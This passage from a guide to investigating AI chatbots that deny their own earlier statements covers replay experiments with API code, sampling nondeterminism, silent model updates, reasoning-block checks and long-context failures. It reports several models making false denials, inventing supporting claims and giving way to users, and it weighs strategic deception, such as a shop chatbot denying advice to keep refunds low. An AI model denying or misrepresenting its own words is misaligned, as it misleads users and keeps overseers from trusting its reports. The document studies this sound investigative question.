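3. Choose the API model closest to the one that wrote the denial.
4. Send this full history about 100 times, each time as a new request, and save every reply.
5. Make a cut history without the disputed statement, and send it the same number of times.
6. Mix up the replies and have someone sort them into denials, "I can't see that" and admissions, without knowing which history produced each one.

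The investigator should edit the replayed conversation to match the suspected cause. If the application may have dropped the oldest messages, the investigator should remove everything from the start of the chat through the statement, because removing the statement alone would leave an unnatural gap. If the application may have compacted the chat, the investigator should replace the older messages with a short summary.

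The painter's full history has nine messages, which are four complete turns and the complaint. Dropping the first four messages removes turns 1 and 2, as the painter's app did. With the nine messages in a list called `messages`, this program runs both versions on an OpenAI model:

```python
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI()
versions = {"full": messages, "cut": messages[4:]}
results = []
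for run in range(100):
    for name, history in versions.items():
        reply = client.responses.create(
            model="the model's dated name", input=history)
        results.append((name, reply.model, reply.output_text))
```

The program alternates between the two versions, so if the company changed something partway through, it would affect both. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, describes a similar precaution of running the compared methods on the same day with a fixed model version where possible.

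Long chats make this expensive. Sending a 40,000-token history 200 times uses 8 million input tokens.

### Why the comparison matters

A single replay tells you little, because one denial with the full history could be a rare accident or the model's usual behavior. Running the full history 100 times gives a rate, but that rate is hard to interpret alone. Zero denials might mean that the model reliably acknowledges its earlier words, or that the replay lacks something that made the original model more likely to deny things. Replaying the cut history as well helps to separate these explanations, because it shows whether the setup can produce the denial at all.

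| Denials with the full history | Denials with the cut history | What the original denial suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Common | The statement was probably missing, unless there was good reason to think it was there |
| Common | Common | Little about the context, since the model tends to deny either way |
| Rare | Rare | Little, since the replay hardly ever reproduces the denial |
| Common | Rare | The statement was more likely there than the investigator thought before |

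The last row looks odd but could happen. A model might report that it can't see the advice when the advice is missing from its context, but deny too much when the advice is there because it disputes the painter's reading of it.

Shortening a conversation could also change the denial rate for reasons unrelated to the statement. A third version that keeps turn 2 but drops the turn about rollers would check for this. If that version produces as many denials as the cut history, the missing advice didn't cause the change.

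### Continuing a shared chat

ChatGPT users can try a cruder replay without writing a program by sharing the chat with someone else, who continues it in their own account. The shared history should stop before the painter's complaint to leave out the denial and the argument that followed. The painter can use "Branch in new chat" to copy the history through turn 4, then share the copy. The recipient pastes in the complaint word for word and regenerates the reply several times.

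The advantage of this method over the API is that the history goes through ChatGPT itself, with the app's system prompt and handling of long chats. But the recipient's settings and plan can affect the result, so the recipient should turn off memory and custom instructions and select the model that wrote the denial, if it's still available.

There is also no good way to make the cut version, because ChatGPT doesn't let users delete one of the assistant's messages from the middle of a chat. The recipient gets a rough denial rate for only one version, and if ChatGPT truncates the history, it may not be clear which one.

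OpenAI says the recipient's copy survives if the painter later deletes the link, so it can at least serve as a record of the first four turns.

### What the replay leaves out

The full system prompt is usually the largest unknown. An instruction such as "correct the user when they misstate what you said" could raise the denial rate in both versions. Anthropic's published prompts are a reasonable substitute for some Claude chats, though they omit the tool descriptions. For other products, the investigator can run the replay without a system prompt, then with two or three plausible ones.

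Memories cause a similar problem because they may have changed since the denial. If the painter's memory page now lists "User is skipping primer", it's worth running the replay with and without that entry.

Files and tool results may also be missing from the export, and a web page that the assistant read in June may have changed since. If the denial was about a file, the investigator should paste in any passages that the export contains instead of attaching the file. Attaching it could give the model more text than it had in the app.

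Message labels are also easy to lose. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends that developers label each earlier assistant message as either commentary or a final answer, and warns that a missing label can make the model treat an interim update as a final answer. An investigator working from a chat export may have to guess which label each message had.

Replaying the whole chat through the API could also give the model messages that the app had dropped, because some API models accept about a million tokens. If the model then acknowledges the statement in 100 out of 100 replays, that shows how it responds when it has the statement, but not whether it had the statement in the original chat.

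Developers investigating a denial in their own product can avoid most of these gaps by saving each request. With OpenAI's API, they can also continue from the stored response just before the denial, but they have to supply any top-level instructions again because those apply only to the request that contains them. Responses attached to a stored conversation don't have the usual 30-day limit, so this can work for older disputes too.

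### Random replies, even at temperature zero

A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice favors the highest scores. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a low temperature, the software picks the most likely token more often. At zero, it always picks that token, which would seem to remove the randomness.

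In practice, some variation remains even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

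The replies differ because the number of other people using the server changes. The server processes many requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the total. In the lab's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. The resulting differences in a model's scores are normally tiny, but they can decide between two tokens that are almost tied. When the lab used software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

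Commercial APIs don't promise that replaying a conversation will produce the same response. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes Anthropic's warning that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic". *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured this variation by counting how many different sequences of actions a model took over five runs of each of 20 questions.

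| Model | Average at temperature 0 | Average at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 |

These are counts of action sequences, so two runs with different wording could still count as the same. That suits a replay, which checks whether the model denied the statement, however it phrased the denial.

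*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this unintended variation hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Server load is therefore unlikely to change the reply if a model almost always acknowledges the primer advice, but it could determine the reply in a temperature-zero run if "I never" and "I did" are about equally likely.

Even where temperature zero is available, it's the wrong setting for estimating a denial rate. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the painter's model starts its reply with "never" 40% of the time and "yes" 60% of the time. By the formula, "never" drops to 31% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0% at zero. An investigator who ran 100 replays at zero would find no denials, although the app might produce them in two chats out of five. *GYROval* reports a related warning from Miller, who gives a true-or-false example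 in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimate and shifted its expected value.

Many current models don't let users choose the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's API returns an error if a program sets the temperature for a reasoning model, and DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but it has no effect. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that the temperature for that model must be 1.0 or left unset. The default temperature is usually the best guess at what the app used.

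Replayed replies can also vary too little. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Gemini 3 Pro at first took identical actions in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, because the cloud service ignored the temperature until the program also set another sampling option. An investigator should check that the replies vary in wording, because 100 identical replies may provide little more evidence than one.

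### Models that change or disappear

A ChatGPT export may name a model family without showing exactly which version replied. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed what AI companies disclose about changes to their models. Of the seven companies that offered both an API and a chatbot, none disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. Someone who replays the chat through an API, even the same afternoon, therefore has to guess which version to use.

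The model name in the API can also be misleading, because the same name may refer to different versions over time. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine companies in the review offered versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. Investigators should use a fixed version if one exists. Some fixed names contain no date, including Anthropic's names for Claude 4.6 and later.

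Using a fixed version still requires some trust, because no company in the review let outsiders verify that the model behind a name was the one the company had documented. To look for hidden changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider) and tracked the probabilities of the first token. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and the sample included no endpoints run by Anthropic or Google.

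Endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times a year. If changes come at a steady rate, an average endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing within a month and 19% within three. OpenAI's endpoints had no changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, which is reassuring but still consistent with a rate of about 0.4 a year.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, required only the models' output text. It used prompts for which two first tokens are nearly tied, so that even a slight change to the model can change which one it outputs. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. In the clearest case, Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model, as its public changelog confirmed. The rate of change was higher than in the earlier study, but most of the endpoints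 were inexpensive, so it's a poor guide to OpenAI's or Anthropic's own services.

Some changes are temporary faults. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's replies for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If such a bug caused a denial, a replay after the repair couldn't reproduce it.

After a company retires a model, the investigator may still find it on another host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service, AWS, listed it for another 143 days, until September. Another host may apply different safety filters or run the model at lower numerical precision, so a replay there matches the original setup less closely. An investigator checking a denial by Claude Fable 5.1 has more time, since AWS plans to keep that model until at least September 2027.

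If no copy of the original model is left, a replay with the successor model is very weak evidence. Companies often train new models to handle disagreements differently, and that is the behavior the replay is meant to measure.

### Reasoning blocks that don't fit the edited history

The cut version is harder to replay on newer Claude models. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, each encrypted block of reasoning that a program sends back works only with the system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these has changed, the API either returns an error or drops the block, depending on a setting.

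Anthropic introduced the check to make it harder for others to copy its models. By editing the messages before a block, a user could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it, and other developers could then train a model on the result. A help article that is also titled Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives the dates and accounts:

| Models | API accounts subject to the check | Other accounts can read the reasoning |
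|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All | Only linked accounts |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Those created since August 31, 2026 | Only linked accounts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Those created since August 31, 2026 | Yes |

The check detects edits like removing the primer advice from the painter's chat. Any reasoning blocks from turns 3 and 4 would fail, because the edited turn, turn 2, came before them. If the investigator chose to have the API drop those blocks, the cut history would lose both the advice and the later reasoning, while the full history would keep both. A difference in denials could then come from the missing advice or the missing reasoning.

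The simplest solution is to leave the earlier reasoning out of both versions. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* confirms that an assistant message doesn't have to start with a thinking block, although models that use the older manual thinking budget have a stricter rule for the last assistant message. A developer who has the original blocks can add a third version, with the full history and all the reasoning. If this third version produces about as many denials as the full history without reasoning, the missing blocks probably don't matter much.

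Someone replaying a chat from the Claude app with these models can't expect to reuse the chat's original reasoning. The reasoning blocks would fail the check without the app's exact system prompt, and some would also need the right account. For models that keep earlier reasoning by default, the missing reasoning is one more difference between the replay and the original.

The account rule is easy to miss because breaking it doesn't cause an error. If a company sends its logs to an outside expert who replays them with Claude Fable 5.2 in an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning and Claude answers without it. The expert can find the dropped blocks listed in the response's `input_transformations` field.

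OpenAI's guide to conversation state similarly advises developers to preserve the history that produced any reasoning they send back. A section called "Keep the prefix unchanged" explains how editing that history affects the reasoning. With OpenAI models, too, it's safest to leave earlier reasoning out of both versions.

Anthropic's check may also help a developer find out what was in the original request. Suppose Claude thought before writing the denial, and the developer saved the whole exchange. The developer resends the exchange from the same account with a new question at the end, and sets the API to return an error if anything has changed. If the request succeeds and `input_transformations` is empty, the messages before the denial should be the same ones Claude received when it wrote the denial. As a control, the developer deletes the disputed statement and checks that the request now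 fails.

Anthropic doesn't offer the check for this purpose, and it wouldn't cover anything the server removed before the model received the request. But it could be stronger evidence than any number of replays, because it concerns the original reply rather than a new one.

### What the counts can show

Suppose the full history produces no denials in 100 runs. The true rate could still be above zero. If each run has probability p of a denial, the chance of getting none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

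(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A quick approximation of the bound is 3/n, where n is the number of runs. The bound is about 14% with 20 runs and about 1% with 300. It applies only to the replay setup on the day of the test, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude denies such statements less than 3% of the time.

Now suppose the model denies the statement in 2% of runs with the full history and 70% with the cut history. A denial is then 35 times as likely when the statement is absent, so if the replay is faithful, the original denial favors absence by 35 to 1. This ratio multiplies whatever odds the investigator had before:

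odds of absence after the denial = odds of absence before × 0.70 / 0.02

The starting odds should come from the other evidence, such as the token count. If the statement was as likely to be absent as present, the odds of absence become 35 to 1, or a 97% probability. But for a short chat in a million-token window, an investigator might start with a 1% probability of absence. In 1,000 disputes like that, there would be 7 denials among the 10 chats where the statement was absent and about 20 among the 990 where it was present. Only about a quarter of the denials would come from chats where the statement was absent.

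The ratio is an estimate. With 2 denials in 100 full runs and 70 in 100 cut runs, its standard 95% interval is about 9 to 140. With 1,000 runs of each and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 23 and 54. If the full history produces no denials, using the 3% upper bound instead of zero gives a more cautious ratio of about 23 to 1, rather than an infinite one.

Doubt about the replay matters more than most of this. Let f be the probability that the replay is faithful, and suppose that if it isn't, the original model would have denied the statement at some rate u whether or not it had it. Then:

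P(denial if absent) = 0.70f + u(1 − f)

P(denial if present) = 0.02f + u(1 − f)

The table uses a u of 30%.

| Probability that the replay is faithful | Ratio favoring absence | Absence after starting at 50% | After starting at 10% | After starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 | 97% | 80% | 26% |
| 95% | 20 | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 80% | 8 | 89% | 48% | 8% |
| 50% | 3 | 76% | 26% | 3% |

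Even a 5% doubt reduces the ratio from 35 to 20, because denials are so rare with the full history that a small chance of an unknown instruction making them common accounts for much of the total. The ratio also depends on u, and with u at 5% it would be about 22 instead of 8 in the 80% row.

After the first hundred or so runs, it's usually better to vary the setup, because extra runs don't make the replay more faithful. The investigator can try another plausible system prompt, add the memory entry, or switch to a neighboring model version. If denials stay rare with the statement and common without it in every setup, those unknowns matter less. If one prompt raises the denial rate with the full history from 2% to 40%, the rate without the statement can be at most 2.5 times as high under that prompt, and the case depends on whether the app used a similar one.

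## When the words were in the context and the assistant denied them

Suppose the painter's app sends the model the whole conversation. The developer has saved the request behind the fifth reply, and it contains the advice from turn 2 word for word: "New plaster doesn't need a primer." The assistant still answers the complaint with "I never advised against a primer." The saved request shows that the assistant denied a statement that was in its context, but the accuser still has to show that the denial was more than an ordinary error.

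The saved request shows what the model received, but not what influenced its reply. A model calculates each new token from the whole context, and any one sentence may have almost no effect. Deception requires an accurate representation of the truth, which a model wouldn't have if it overlooked turn 2 or misread it.

### Five explanations and how to test them

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
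|---|---|---|---|
| The model failed to use the old text | More denials when the chat is long or full of similar messages | Denials become rare when the investigator cuts unrelated turns but keeps the advice | The denial repeats a detail that appears only in the advice |
| A stock disclaimer about memory | Much the same sentence whatever the user asks about | The assistant also disclaims a harmless remark from one turn earlier | It readily confirms other old remarks |
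| Reinterpretation under challenge | The answer depends on how the complaint words the advice | The denial disappears when the user quotes the advice exactly | The assistant denies the exact quotation too |
| Giving way to the user's framing | The answer follows whatever the question assumes | "You told me to skip it, didn't you?" gets a yes, and "You never told me to skip it, did you?" gets a no | The denial stays the same when the user insists on the opposite |
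| Strategic deception | Denials appear when the truth would get in the way of some goal | The reasoning mentions the advice and plans to hide it, or denials stop when the investigator removes the incentive | Denials are just as common when nothing depends on the answer |

Each test needs several runs, as with any replay. It also needs a new copy of the conversation that stops before the denial, because the first denial could influence every later answer in the original chat.

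### Overlooking text in a long conversation

In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that models did best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of a long input, and that accuracy fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), the models in that study included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 1.3, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest.

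A test called MRCR comes closer to the painter's situation. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about tapirs. It then has to find one particular reply among the similar ones, such as the second poem, and reproduce it. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) used the test on inputs of up to 128,000 words, and *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it on inputs of up to a million tokens. OpenAI also published MRCR results when it released GPT-6 Astra.

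| Source and date | Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and Attia, September 2025 | Palmyra X5, the top scorer | 26% (up to 128,000 words) | None |
| Mai and Attia, September 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 21% (up to 128,000 words) | None |
| Huang and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 88% (8,000 to 128,000 tokens) | 47% (8,000 to 1 million tokens) |
| Huang and colleagues, May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% (8,000 to 128,000 tokens) | 50% (8,000 to 1 million tokens) |
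| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 73.8% (512,000 to 1 million tokens) |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000 to 1 million tokens) |

The three groups scored the test differently, so their figures can be compared only within each source. Huang and colleagues averaged scores over a range of lengths, and their wider range includes the shorter inputs. For inputs between 128,000 and a million tokens, the average works out at about 42% for GPT-5.2 and 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Huang and colleagues' program also cut the middle out of any input too long for a model's window, so missing text caused part of the decline for models with smaller windows.

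The decline also varied by model and task. Across all of Huang and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5% of its score when the range widened to a million tokens, while a version of GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%. GPT-5.2 still scored 98% at learning from examples in the input, though its score for finding an earlier reply had nearly halved.

If GPT-4.1 denied something it had said 100,000 tokens earlier, it could very plausibly have overlooked the text. That explanation is much less plausible for GPT-6 Astra, with two reservations. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, and a quick reply in ChatGPT may involve much less effort. MRCR prompts also specify exactly which reply to find, whereas the painter only complains about peeling paint and paraphrases the advice, so the model first has to recognize that turn 2 is relevant.

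Harder tasks do cause trouble for fairly recent models. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well on the easier tasks, but scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, describes two errors that could easily produce a false denial. Some agents found the right evidence but later misquoted its values. Another agent looked through 100 products, assumed it had seen the whole catalog, and concluded that no suitable product existed.

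Long inputs can also produce the opposite error. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things that weren't in the documents. In a dispute over an old message, that tendency would lead to a false admission more often than a false denial.

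### Short chats and confused authorship

The painter's chat has only five turns, so length is a poor explanation for the denial. But models can mishandle short conversations too. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user reveal tasks, such as arithmetic problems, one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole task at once. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording wasn't the main problem. Scores dropped even in two-turn conversations.

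The results also became less predictable, with the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same task more than doubling to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies can lead a model to mix up the user's requirements with those from its own earlier messages. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested for this kind of confusion in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They had six open-weight models from the Gemma and Llama families work through a series of word pairs. The user supplied both words in some pairs, and the model had to make up the second word in others. The model then had to identify where the second word came from.

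When the models were asked immediately whose words were whose, they recognized their own every time. When they were asked only after a whole series of pairs, without feedback, they recognized 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's. The average, 57%, is not much better than guessing. One version of Gemma attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs, while Llama 3.3 70B did much better than the rest. After the delay, the models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right.

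A model that makes this mistake could have the painter's advice in its context and still attribute it to the painter. The study is only suggestive, though, because it used single words and small or older models. Ranjan and colleagues also left the context length at the software's default, so some early pairs may have been missing, and truncation would then have caused those errors.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a naturally occurring example. Bensen and a model had written a document together, and Bensen asked whether "we" were sneaking the wrong material into its methodology section. The model replied that "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section". Both had contributed to the problem, but the reply mentioned only Bensen. To a user this can look like dodging blame, much like "Skipping the primer was your decision", but a model that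 had confused who wrote what would produce the same sentence.

### Disclaimers, reinterpretations and leading questions

A stock disclaimer becomes a denial when the assistant draws a conclusion from it, as in "I don't retain earlier messages, so I couldn't have told you that." The conclusion is false because the application resent the earlier messages. Models probably learn such sentences from text about chatbots without memory features. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its capabilities, but gives no separate figure for claims about memory.

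Reinterpretation is harder to spot because the reply addresses the assistant's earlier words. The assistant might say, "I said the plaster didn't need a primer, but I never advised against using one." That could be a fair distinction or a weak excuse. It would fail if the assistant had written "Skip the primer", because that is advice against using one.

Models can also reverse the meaning of a message they have just received. In Bensen's other case, a frustrated programmer wrote that the team would return to a framework and unify it later, but needed a quick way out today. The model called this the right decision but listed "no 'later we'll unify'" among its rules for the escape plan. It had turned the programmer's commitment into something to avoid, although the words were in the message directly above. Bensen later showed the exchange to models from ten families, and none identified the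 reversal without help. The evidence is limited because Bensen chose the cases from his own sessions, judged all the answers alone and changed the prompts during the study.

Giving way to the user doesn't fit the painter's case. The painter insisted that the assistant had given the advice, so a model that gave way would have admitted it. The problem is well documented, though. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions. Models that had at first declined to choose an answer later switched to wrong suggestions about as often as to correct ones, at rates of up to 50%. Giving way better explains a denial that follows a leading question, such as "You'd never tell anyone to skip the primer, would you?"

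### What would point to deception

A deceptive denial would serve some goal, and it's hard to see one in an ordinary chat about painting a bathroom. Researchers have repeatedly observed the failures involved in the other explanations, so those are the better starting assumption. That could change if, for example, a paint shop ran the chatbot and its system prompt said that customers who followed bad advice could claim a refund, but the assistant should keep refunds low.

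An investigator could then replay the chat with and without the instruction about refunds, keeping turn 2 in both versions. If the assistant denied the advice in 40% of runs with the instruction and 2% without it, overlooked text would be a poor explanation, because both versions contained the text. The incentive would clearly matter, although the model might have read the instruction as an order to deny liability, in which case the shop would bear much of the blame.

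The investigator also has to separate false statements from unhelpful ones. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) makes this distinction with a strict rubric for customer service agents. The judge must list every factual claim the agent made and compare each with the known policy. Inventing a fee or a technical restriction counts as a false claim, even if the customer wasn't entitled to anything. Omitting information or steering the customer toward another option doesn't. By that standard, "A plasterer could advise you better" is evasive, while "This system can't give advice about primers" is false if the system did exactly that in turn 2.

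A false statement that helps the assistant's case doesn't prove that the assistant planned to deceive the user. In an example from *FIGS* (2026), a user was worried about telling someone called Elena about freelance work. The model tried to reassure the user by claiming "you told me you once asked her" about it, but the user had never said so. The invention supported the model's argument, but a model that writes whatever fits its argument could produce the same sentence without any plan to deceive.

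### How often answers contradict retrieved text

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) measured how often a model contradicts text that a memory system has just given it. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about ten conversations of roughly 600 turns each.

The researchers compared three ways of storing the conversations: as raw chunks of three turns, as lists of extracted facts, and as summaries of each session. They searched each store by meaning, by keywords, and by both with another model reranking the results. In each of the nine setups, GPT-5-mini received the top five memories, and a judge model classified its wrong answers.

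| Type of wrong answer | Share of all questions, across the nine setups |
|---|---|
| The memories didn't contain enough information | 11.4% to 46.3% |
| At least one relevant memory was there, but the answer was still wrong | 3.9% to 8.1% |
| The answer directly contradicted the memories | 0.4% to 1.4% |

The lowest row is about 6 to 22 answers per setup. The researchers also had 200 wrong answers classified by people, who found seven contradictions. The judge had identified six of them.

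The questions behind these figures were about conversations between two other people, so GPT-5-mini had no earlier statements of its own to deny. Nobody accused it of anything or disputed its answers. The figures therefore don't show that a chatbot denies its own words about 1% of the time.

The percentages are also shares of all the questions, including many for which the search found nothing useful. An answer can hardly contradict memories that don't mention its subject, so the rate of contradiction could be higher among questions where the model did have the relevant memory.

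The categories don't match the dispute very well either. Suppose a memory records some advice and the model answers that nobody gave any. The judge might call that a contradiction or a failure to use a relevant memory, and the second category was several times as common. Yuan and colleagues also tested only one model and gave it five memories at a time, which are much easier to search than a long chat. Their results are better evidence about where memory systems fail, and most of the failures they found were in the search.

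### Why a later confession is weak evidence

If the painter pastes turn 2 into the chat, the assistant will probably apologize and admit that it gave the advice, which the pasted text already shows. An apology is likely after either an honest mistake or a failed attempt to deceive, so it does little to show which one happened.

The model's explanation of why it did something isn't much better. Without its original reasoning, the model has to infer a reason from the visible conversation, which by now includes the user's accusation. A user who asks "Why did you lie to me?" has already told the model that it lied.

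*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, while helping with a research project, made three unsupported claims alongside accurate tables of results. One of the claims wrongly described what a script did. After the researcher challenged the model and the source documents were checked, it wrote that the claims were "statements I invented to sound complete", not errors of memory.

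The researcher could check the claim about the script by opening the file, but couldn't confirm from any file that the model had wanted "to sound complete". An unflattering explanation is a natural continuation of a conversation in which someone has just exposed several errors, so being unflattering doesn't show that the confession is candid. If a chatbot tells the painter that it lied to avoid blame, the investigator should look for that motive in any saved reasoning and test whether the denials depend on that motive.

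## What readers, users and operators can each verify

The painter's developer could show that turn 2 was in the context only because the developer had saved the request. The painter had no such record, and neither would a stranger who saw two screenshots of the argument online. Each of the three can check a different part of the accusation.

### Five positions

| Observer | Who wrote the words | Branch | Model | Context | Cause of the denial |
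|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of a screenshot | No, since anyone can edit an image | No | A name, if it's on the screen | No | No |
| Reader of a shared link | Yes, for the messages on the page | Probably, if both messages are on one page | Sometimes a name | An estimate, if the page has the whole chat | No |
| Account holder with an export | Yes | Yes, for ChatGPT | Often a name for ChatGPT, but not the exact version | An estimate | Rarely |
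| Developer with full request logs | Yes | Yes | The name the API gives | Yes, unless the company's server removed or summarized something | Replays can narrow it down |
| The company | Yes, if it kept the chat | Yes, if it kept the branches | The exact version | Yes, if it kept the input | Faults in its software, but often not why the model chose the words |

The account holder also knows things that may not be in any file, such as which plan they were on that day, whether memory was on, and whether they had stopped a reply halfway.

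A user can check a conversation in their own export, but the export doesn't prove to others what was said, because it is a plain text file that the user could edit as easily as a screenshot. A user who wants others to believe them can publish a shared link and use the export to fill in details missing from the shared page.

Developers have the same problem, since they write the program that produces the log. If they use OpenAI's API, they can offer something closer to a shared link by letting a skeptic look at OpenAI's stored copy of the response, if it hasn't expired.

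### Screenshots of Perplexity

A user of Perplexity, an AI search engine, reported that the chatbot gave instructions for some JavaScript code and then denied giving them. The user provided screenshots as evidence.

If the screenshots are genuine and show both messages in full, the assistant wrote the instructions and later made a false statement about them. That would justify a complaint about the product. But the same pictures could have come about in several ways:

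- The application had truncated the conversation, so the instructions were no longer in the context.
- The application had compacted it, and the summary mentioned the user's web page but not the code.
- The user had regenerated a reply, and the instructions were on the other branch.
- The instructions were in the context, but the model overlooked them or took them for the user's own.
- The model had the instructions and denied them to serve some goal.

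A screenshot of the two messages would look the same under every explanation. In the replay calculation, the likelihood ratio between any two explanations is therefore about 1, so the screenshot doesn't change the odds.

The amount of text between the two messages could help show which explanation is right. So could a line of code that appears in the denial but that the user hadn't repeated. A reader who sees only the two messages can't check either point, so the user should publish everything in between.

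Exporting the session is the usual remedy, but a long export may be incomplete. In *Tell HN*, a forum post from January 2026, eth0up tested Perplexity sessions of 1 to 170 pages and reports that saving one as a PDF loses a substantial amount of content at around 90 pages. A support representative said the feature exports separate "threads" that the user has to select individually, but eth0up found no way to select them.

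This is one user's report, and Perplexity may have changed the feature since. But Perplexity may have written the JavaScript instructions even if they are missing from a long PDF. Before relying on such a file, the user can search it for a few messages that are still visible in the chat. If some of those are missing too, the user can't tell from the PDF whether Perplexity wrote the instructions.

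### A complete transcript about tequila

On November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user asked it for a drink with beets in it. By the end, the user was asking whether ChatGPT was gaslighting people. The user published the conversation the same day and said it was complete.

ChatGPT first suggested a beet margarita. When the user asked for something without alcohol, it replaced the tequila with orange juice and explained that the juice was similarly sweet. It then said that tequila isn't usually considered sweet. The user asked how tequila could add sweetness if it wasn't sweet, and ChatGPT answered that it has "a relatively high sugar content" compared to other types of alcohol. That is the disputed statement. Three more turns followed:

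1. The user objected that tequila has no sugar. ChatGPT agreed, then added that, "as I mentioned in my previous response", tequila has a relatively high sugar content.
2. The user asked whether the sweetness came from something else. ChatGPT replied that it had not been referring to sweetness from sugar.
3. The user quoted the phrase "relatively high sugar content" back. ChatGPT replied that in saying this it "was not suggesting that tequila contains sugar". It had meant that tequila has less alcohol and more water and flavor compounds.

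Since the transcript is complete, a reader can estimate whether the statement was still in the context at the end. The eleven turns come to about 1,150 words. ChatGPT's last reply accounts for about 140 of those, and the other 1,010 were its input. At 0.75 words per token, that is about 1,350 tokens of input and 185 of output.

Sources from the time disagree about how much text ChatGPT could handle at once. Boaz (2023), in *Memento and Large Language Models*, gives the lowest figure, 2,048 tokens for input and output combined. *The Cognitive Divergence* lists 4,096 tokens at launch. *ChatGPT* (2023), an explainer for students, describes a small test of that figure. The writer asked the chatbot to remember the word "ampersand", pasted in filler text and asked for the word back. ChatGPT recalled the word after a short block of filler but not after one of 4,098 tokens. However, in the forum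 thread *13,000 tokens back*, a user reports that ChatGPT recited the opening words of a conversation after about 13,000 tokens.

The disagreement doesn't matter here. Even with the smallest window,

1,350 + 185 = 1,535 ≤ 2,048

which leaves about 500 tokens for hidden instructions and message labels. If those took more room than that, an application that dropped the oldest messages first would have started with the beet recipes. The text from the disputed statement through the user's last message is only about 320 words, or 430 tokens.

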